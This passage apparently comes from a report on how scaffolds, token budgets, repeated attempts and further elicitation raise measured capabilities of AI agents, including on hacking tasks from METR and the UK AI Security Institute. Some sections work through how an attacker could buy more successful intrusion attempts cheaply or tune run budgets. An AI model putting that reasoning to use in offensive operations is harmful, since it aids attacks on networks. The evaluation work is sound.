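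HAL's own team also underestimated a model. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 33% on CORE-Bench Hard with the general scaffold and 42% with CORE-Agent, which researchers had built for this benchmark. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 78%, at roughly half the cost of the CORE-Agent run. The announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, says the team checked the results over three days. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page adds that the advantage was especially large after the team corrected some grading errors by hand.

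The model hadn't changed during that week. In the first test, capable evaluators had used a scaffold made for the task and still missed almost half of what the model could do.

### Tests that found little difference

METR tested whether its time horizon estimates were too low because it used simple scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, on its own suite of tasks. To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR used a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the results at random and comparing the scaffolds each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

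METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the commercial products. It read transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Earlier trials with other models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had not shown major improvements either.

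A result like this doesn't rule out a moderate difference. METR thought that small changes to the two products, such as telling agents not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better, though it doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. But a gain as large as the one on CORE-Bench would have been hard to miss.

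The comparison by Vats and Golev also found small differences in success. They used 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro and gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With so few tasks, the 8-point gap could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, but a real difference of 10 points can't be ruled out either.

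The scaffolds differed far more in their reported token use. Goose reported 28,000 to 37,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode reported 1.1 to 1.5 million, about 40 times as many. OpenCode's agents took only slightly more turns, so Vats and Golev looked for the cause in the amount of text per turn and in how each scaffold counts tokens.

How each scaffold counts tokens probably matters a lot. Goose's figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to only about 750 tokens a turn, which is implausibly low if the scaffold sends its instructions and the history to the model every time. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals both include text reread from a cache, differ by less than a factor of two. The choice of scaffold can affect cost, but the 40-fold figure probably exaggerates the effect.

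### Why the findings differ

Several of these studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, which makes it possible to compare the effect of scaffolds on one model:

| Tasks | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent, 42% | Claude Code, 78% |
| SWE-bench Pro | SEAL, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.1% | 57.8% |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | ReAct | Claude Code, no clear difference |

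Zhang and colleagues cite the SWE-bench Pro scores from a leaderboard kept by the software vendor Morph. SEAL is the standard scaffold for SWE-bench Pro. Vats and Golev take the Terminal-Bench scores from the paper that introduced that benchmark. Different teams ran these tests, and their budgets and settings may have differed along with the scaffolds.

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. A gain is the difference between a model's scores under two scaffolds, so it can be large because the better scaffold is excellent or because the worse one hinders the model. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discards the model's reasoning, HAL's general scaffold does badly at software repair, and the minimal harness in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues lacks even retries. METR's ReAct is simple, but it lets the model act, see the result and try again, which may be most of what Claude Opus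 4.5 needs. Gundlach and colleagues state that their results are relative to HAL's general scaffold.

The control program's effect also depends on the task. A coding agent that forgets something can often reopen the file, but an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has to redo any reasoning it has lost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gained at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified by switching to the interface it later used for ARC-AGI-3. METR also notes that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, whereas its own tests run unattended. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user.

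Even within one benchmark, an average can hide differences between tasks. On tasks that involved writing a new program, the two models that Vats and Golev tested succeeded 69% of the time in OpenHands-SDK and 38% in each of the other scaffolds. Each scaffold had only 16 of these trials, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. OpenHands-SDK did worse than OpenCode on several other kinds of task, so their averages came out equal.

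Some models may also do better in the scaffold they were trained with. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the history, so a scaffold that deletes those messages creates conditions the model was not trained for. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better on web tasks with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. But joint training cannot explain everything in the table, because Claude Code greatly helped Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench but did not clearly help it on METR's tasks.

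Finally, a scaffold's makers may have fitted it to a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, included real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt, so they excluded its results. Epoch AI warns that adapting a harness to each model risks improving little besides the test score. Such overfitting makes a scaffold's gains look larger than they would be on other tasks. It is less likely to explain the CORE-Bench result, because there a scaffold based on a general commercial product beat one designed for the benchmark.

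An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do cannot tell in advance which of these situations applies. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. Starace suggests trying at least one alternative, which takes less work and would be enough to reveal some of the largest gaps.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should matter less as models improve. Guo and colleagues say developers increasingly train models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes. A model that checks its own work when run in a plain loop leaves fewer mistakes for a scaffold to catch, which may be why METR found no advantage in more elaborate products. Epoch AI says scaffolds have more effect on weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by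 up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11.

Starace tested the claim that the choice of scaffold matters less for better models. On the easier GAIA questions, excluding interrupted runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, consistent with the claim. But on the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points for the same models. Starace concluded that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

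That conclusion depends on the ReAct runs, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Haiku's scores differed by about 25 points at both levels, while Sonnet's and Opus's never differed by more than 4. This fairer comparison supports the claim for Claude models, but it covers only three of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is an exception because it is a leading model, yet its scores differed by 11 points on the harder questions.

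Zhang and colleagues argue against the claim, noting that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved but did not remove them. They also argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but if the system has no way to detect and correct the rest, the model can't supply one. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to the second argument. Astra is far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet at its maximum reasoning setting it scored 36 points lower when the harness discarded its reasoning than when the harness kept it. At the low setting, the gap was 80 points, so more reasoning made up for part of the lost memory but not all.

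The error arithmetic helps to explain how both sides can be right. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, catching half of its mistakes raises its success rate on a 30-step task from 74% to 86%. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 25 for the model that gets each step right 95% of the time. But on a 150-step task, the same checking raises the better model's success rate from 22% to 47%, which is again a gain of 25 points. The benefit of a scaffold should therefore shrink on a fixed benchmark as models improve, even if it stays just as large on the longest tasks that people attempt.

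How much scaffolds matter in the future will depend on whether tasks grow longer as fast as models' error rates fall, and on how many mistakes models learn to catch without prompting. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but they acknowledge that HAL's data cover too short a period to show a trend.

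## How spending more computation on a task raises measured capability

Even when the model, tools and scaffold are fixed, people can choose how much computation to use on each task. Researchers call this *inference compute* or *test-time compute*, and usually count it in tokens. A programmer with the invoicing bug could let one agent work for ten times as long, or start 50 agents separately and keep any patch that passes the shop's tests. An agent that works longer has more time to explore and undo its mistakes, and each separate attempt is another chance to start well.

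### Many attempts at one task

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an evaluator who allowed one attempt would record a 2% success rate. The chance of at least one success rises to 64% with 50 attempts and 99% with 228.

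The formula describes a single task. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that applying it to a whole benchmark's average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, 50 attempts at each should solve about 64. But if it has a 20% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other 90, 50 attempts at each will solve only those ten.

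Real benchmarks usually lie somewhere between these cases. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often grows according to a type of power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to a few very hard problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with more attempts, but the very hard problems slow the average decline. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that if the unsolved share falls as *k* to the power −α, where *k* is the number of attempts, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. For α = 0.3, each halving multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten.

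The attempts may also affect one another or fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance of success below what the formula gives. An agent may fail 50 times because it misreads the same error message each time. Or its first failure may alert the network's owner, who then locks the account. Evaluators normally reset the environment between attempts, but a real target stays as the last attempt left it.

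The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success, as Project Naptime's verifier could. Without an automatic check, people often choose the most common answer or have another model score the samples. Brown and colleagues found that these methods stopped improving beyond several hundred samples, as METR notes in a July 2026 review of capability metrics. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes a sampling method that made correct answers more common but could make the leading wrong answer more common still, in which case choosing the most common answer would not work any better.

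### One longer attempt

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. Until recently, extra computation had rarely changed the results of such tests, because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compressed old material so the agents could keep working.

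The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. Success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

A *capability curve* plots success against computation. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

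AISI illustrates what this could mean for a safety decision with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.64 doublings of the budget (log₂ 25), or an average of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, if a developer treated 20% as the danger level, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. The figures are invented, and the trend could not continue past 100%, but a developer who tested only at 2 million tokens could wrongly conclude that the model was below the danger level at larger budgets too.

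The same 50 million tokens could instead be split into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every task had a 5% chance of success per short attempt, the earlier formula gives a 72% chance of at least one success, far better than the single long attempt. But a 5% score could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never the rest. Then 25 short attempts would still score 5%, and only longer attempts could raise the score. AISI's models solved some tasks only late in an attempt, which suggests that part of its suite is like this.

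AISI had too few runs to estimate exact success rates, and it could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. It also tested only hacking tasks.

### Beyond hacking tasks

AISI then tested large budgets in other fields. Its *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, and that budgets of up to 5 million improved it by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are probably relative increases, because the technical paper behind the post gives an average gain of only 11.9 points on that exam, even over a wider range of budgets.

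That paper is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 through the same ReAct-style scaffold, and compared the largest budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
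| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are much smaller than AISI's 25%, but they are measured from a different starting point. Published software tests often allow far more than 1 million tokens, and with that much the models have already made most of the gains that this scaffold can bring. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss a good deal of those gains. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

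The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and got credit if any was right. In half of the runs, it also learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The larger gain is a poor guide to how a model would do on questions whose answers nobody can check, but it is more realistic for software, where an agent often has tests to run.

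McFadyen and colleagues also split each budget into ten shorter attempts and counted a success if any attempt worked. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro. On software repairs, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because below that the short attempts had too few tokens to finish. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget.

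Feedback from the environment probably explains much of the value of a long attempt. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared different ways of using the same number of tokens, testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. At 5,000 tokens, an agent that acted on feedback solved 93% of the tasks, compared with 78% for the best of several independent answers and 73% for longer reasoning alone. At 1,000 tokens, independent answers did best, perhaps because the agent had few tokens left to act on what it learned.

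### Why fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first

Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour that a task would take a skilled person. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it can make a full attempt at a two-hour task but runs out of tokens halfway through a five-hour one. The evaluator records a failure on every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable the agent is.

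AISI found evidence that tasks which take people longer also need more tokens, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1.0 means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

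AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These figures are rough. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so if token use grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), a week-long task would take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But the step from thousands to billions is usually much larger.

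The relationship also has many exceptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results on six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six within the cap. By contrast, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

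Longer tasks use more tokens partly because they contain more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more to do the same work better. As tasks get larger, an agent's cost stays at about the same fraction of a person's, but that fraction rises when more is spent on the same work, and the returns eventually level off. The 50-million-token runs in AISI's March study cost less than $60 each, whereas 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000 even at $50 an hour. At those prices, an attacker would have little reason to stop at the number of tokens the evaluator used.

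### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It had capped the models at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that the cap led it to understate what the models could do, but without it the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

In July, AISI estimated horizons at several token budgets. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Using twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long, or 50% to 60% longer for each doubling of the budget.

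Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so progress looked faster at larger budgets. Among models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are much shorter than the 4.7-month doubling time, which was measured over a longer period.

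The 14-hour figure is probably imprecise. In May, AISI's longest hacking task would have taken an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is extrapolated from its fitted curve. Experts had also estimated the length of many tasks rather than timing them.

The comparison may overstate the gain from a larger budget. AISI obtained its low-budget results by cutting off long runs and counting later successes as failures. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows how many tokens it can use. An agent that expects to have 50 million tokens may explore slowly at first, while the same agent with 2.5 million might hurry and finish. In that case, cutting off the long run would understate what the agent can do with the smaller budget.

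### Where more computation stops helping

On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools and little to check their answers against. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can test its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the automatic grader could also have caused the plateau.

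The effect of more computation varies even within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared agents that attack systems with agents that investigate attacks. It found that the attacking agents improved with more computation, while the investigating agents depended more on using their tools carefully and looking in the right records.

METR has found smaller gains on software tasks. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and judged the benefit beyond 5 million to be modest. In METR's scaffold comparison, quadrupling the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 also barely changed its time horizon. Yet Opus 4.5 was one of ten models whose scores were still rising at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. Since both results are for the same model, the difference must come from the tasks or the scaffolds.

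More reasoning can lower the score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 competition mathematics problems and found that extra tokens became harmful beyond about 12,000. Training can also change how much a model gains from extra tokens. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), models trained under a fixed token limit became more accurate within that limit but gained less from larger budgets afterwards.

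A weaker model can't always match a stronger one by using more computation. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs roughly 25 times as much inference computation to perform equally well. The ratio varies with the task, and larger models have a greater advantage on long, hard tasks.

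### Long sessions and fresh starts

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when continuing a long session starts to achieve less than starting again with the same amount of computation. They chose 14 problems whose solutions can keep improving, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code for graphics chips. Four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens each.

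Scores on different problems have different units, so the team converted them to Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of having the better result. If one person makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person has the best one are *n* to *m*. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives a lead of exactly 400 points on any problem, as long as no two attempts tie.

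Several agents at first gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, probably because they could build on their earlier work. Scores kept rising after that, but each further tenfold increase added less. With all the problems pooled, every agent was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. Expert programmers in past contests, by contrast, gained more from later doublings of their time than from earlier ones.

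On one packing problem, the agent's gains fell below the yardstick at 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then split 100 million tokens among one, three or ten sessions. Three sessions scored 264 points higher than one and 355 points higher than ten, which corresponds to getting the better result about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. The team suspects that agents commit to an approach early and find it hard to abandon.

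This limits what a single session can achieve, but someone with money left can start another. Elo ratings are also based on which result is better, not by how much, so these curves can't be compared directly with AISI's success rates.

The number of tokens needed for a higher score also grows exponentially along AISI's straight line, even if the model never reaches a plateau. In AISI's illustrative case, the first gain of 5.4 points takes an extra 2 million tokens, while the same gain starting from 30% takes an extra 50 million.

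### Cost per success

An attacker who needs to succeed only once may care more about the cost of a success than about the success rate. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed measuring the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average in AISI's 50-million-token runs, an agent with a 2% success rate would cost $500 per success. A criminal might pay that for access to a company's network.

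The number of tokens used per success also depends on how long each attempt may run. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, this number follows a U-shaped curve as the budget for each attempt grows. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at very large ones because runs that have already gone wrong keep using tokens. Evaluators can use this curve to help choose a test budget. An attacker could also use it, by stopping each run near the budget that takes the fewest tokens per success and starting another.

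### What cheaper tokens change

Suppose an attacker has $500 and each attempt costs $10 with a 2% chance of success. The money buys 50 attempts and a 64% chance that at least one works. If the price of tokens halves, it buys 100 attempts and an 87% chance. If the attacker instead spends the money on longer attempts, halving the price doubles the affordable token budget, which adds 5.4 points in AISI's illustrative case. A tenfold fall in price would add about 18 points. In each case the attacker moves further along the same capability curve, with no change to the model.

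Storing text that an agent will reread can have the same effect at existing prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens. Text costs 25% extra the first time, when the provider stores it, and 90% less each time it is reread. The agent described earlier that rereads its whole history takes in 1,325,000 tokens over 50 steps, but only 51,000 of them are new. Reading them all would cost $6.63 at full price, or about $0.96 with storage. The model's output costs the same either way, so the total bill falls by a smaller percentage.

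Many price cuts come from a new model that does the same work for less money. OpenAI claims in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Terra matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. Buyers get much the same benefit as from a price cut on GPT-5.5, but a new release at least gives the developer an occasion to test the model. METR cites a finding by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require higher spending. An ability that only a well-funded group can afford when a model is released may therefore become affordable later to people with much less money.

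## How much a released model can still improve, and how evaluators allow for it

People can get more out of a released model even if tokens never become cheaper. They can write a better scaffold, connect new tools, improve the prompts, or train the model a little further on examples of the work they want it to do. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation methods, notes that researchers have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. An evaluator who tests a model today therefore needs to estimate how much others might improve it before the next test.

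### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points can be a big improvement on one benchmark and a small one on another. To compare techniques across benchmarks, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score with a technique, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is *C′*/*C*.

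Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 3 points to a benchmark score, and a new scaffold adds 12. Four doublings would add as much as the scaffold, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 2⁴, or 16. In general, if a doubling adds *s* points and a technique adds *g* points, the gain is 2^(*g*/*s*). Small errors in *s* can change the result greatly. The same 12 points would equal an 8-fold increase in compute if a doubling added 4 points, and a 64-fold increase if it added 2.

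Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
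| An agent that searches through possible solutions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Having a second model rate 100 answers and submit the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts the benefit of elicitation as equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, but the benefit can be larger. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, because the published results often showed only that a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3, which had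 taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A technique can also have a large compute-equivalent gain because extra training does little for that benchmark. By one calculation, cleaned text plus majority voting improved results on a mathematics test as much as 1.2 million times the training compute would, and the researchers found some of these results implausible. When no bare model can do a task at all, *C′* doesn't exist, so this measure can't quantify the gap between a bare model and an agent. Gains from separate techniques probably don't multiply. Two techniques with gains of 16 times each may together give much less than 256 times, though the researchers found too little data to tell.

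### Why the first round of elicitation helps most

METR got a more modest result when it tried to improve a model that OpenAI had already prepared for use. In March 2024 it reported tests of several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which included repairing servers, answering research questions and building small web services. In a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded about 30%. METR put the difference at 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the gain from switching its best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

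METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and trained another model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose by only 8 more points, to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

Both findings can be right because they measure gains from different baselines. Davidson and colleagues count a developer's own fine-tuning as one of their techniques, so OpenAI's 26 points are the kind of gain they surveyed. Most of their other estimates also compare a model that uses a technique with one that doesn't. METR added its 8 points after OpenAI had already taught GPT-4 to follow instructions.

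Both results can be roughly compared in terms of training compute. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 took between 10 and 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was worth about 26 points, and each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, METR's 8 points were equivalent to using about two to four times the training compute. This estimate is crude because the two models differed in more than compute, but it is lower than most of the gains in the survey.

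METR's result does not set a limit on later improvement. OpenAI allowed METR only a restricted form of fine-tuning, and few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was. Extra effort could also make performance worse. Auto-GPT and a ready-made ReAct agent both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

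### Later evidence of larger gaps

The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Verified. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a plain scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it scored about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Anthropic had already trained the model competently to follow instructions and use tools, so the 29 extra points were a gain beyond what post-training had achieved.

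This comparison was not controlled, because the best scaffolds typically use more computation and their makers often write instructions specifically for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault and testing the repair. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would lead plain ones by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 11 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because people had put far less effort into it. A small known gap can therefore mean that few people have tried to build better agents for that benchmark.

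In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could do with a small budget and no outside help. They tested an agent built on an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. The original agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, the researchers raised this by more than 40%, equivalent to solving at least 29 exercises instead of 21. The computing cost less than $36.

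Part of this gain comes from repeated attempts, since the improved agent could try an exercise more than once. But repetition alone did less well than the best method, in which the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, and it improved on exercises it had not seen. Longer training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of making several.

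An attacker who gets only one chance can't retry with better instructions. They can still improve the agent beforehand, but this takes practice tasks and usually more computation, so eight hours on one chip improves the agent less than it would if the attacker could retry.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

People no longer have to make these improvements by hand. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent edits its own scaffold while the underlying model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower, because a weaker version may lead to a better one later.

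Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The final agent could view and replace single passages instead of whole files, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately made the first agent simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the plain scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, so some of the rise from 20% probably made up for a poor start. The final 50% is also lower than the 62.2% reached with a scaffold designed by people. But the final scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that had not written it, which scored 19.0% with the first scaffold and 59.5% with the final one.

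One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model usage fees. Later systems work faster. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while it works on a task.

Rewriting a scaffold uses computation that an attacker could instead use for more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at similar budgets on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the average success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the right-hand column, the agents could run the task's tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five tries succeeded.

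| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Five versions of a scaffold shared by all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Five versions of a scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting the shared scaffold did worse than plain repetition in both columns. With tests available, a single attempt using a rewritten scaffold succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about 2 points more than with the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five tries. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting the scaffold for each game scored 80% higher than repeatedly refining attempts with a fixed scaffold. They think the unfamiliar games leave more room for improvement and give the agent more detailed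 feedback.

A better scaffold can make a model more reliable on tasks it already solves sometimes, or let it solve tasks it never could before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by running each task many times. On 100 legal questions, a rewritten scaffold raised a small open model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. But over 64 attempts per question, the model solved 53 questions at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one, so the new scaffold had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve.

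The other kind of gain occurred when the agent could gather information. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the old scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never reached the necessary article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found, and answered correctly 122 times out of 128. An attacker who can retry easily has less need of a scaffold that only makes success more frequent, but even unlimited retries with the old scaffold seem unlikely to have answered this question.

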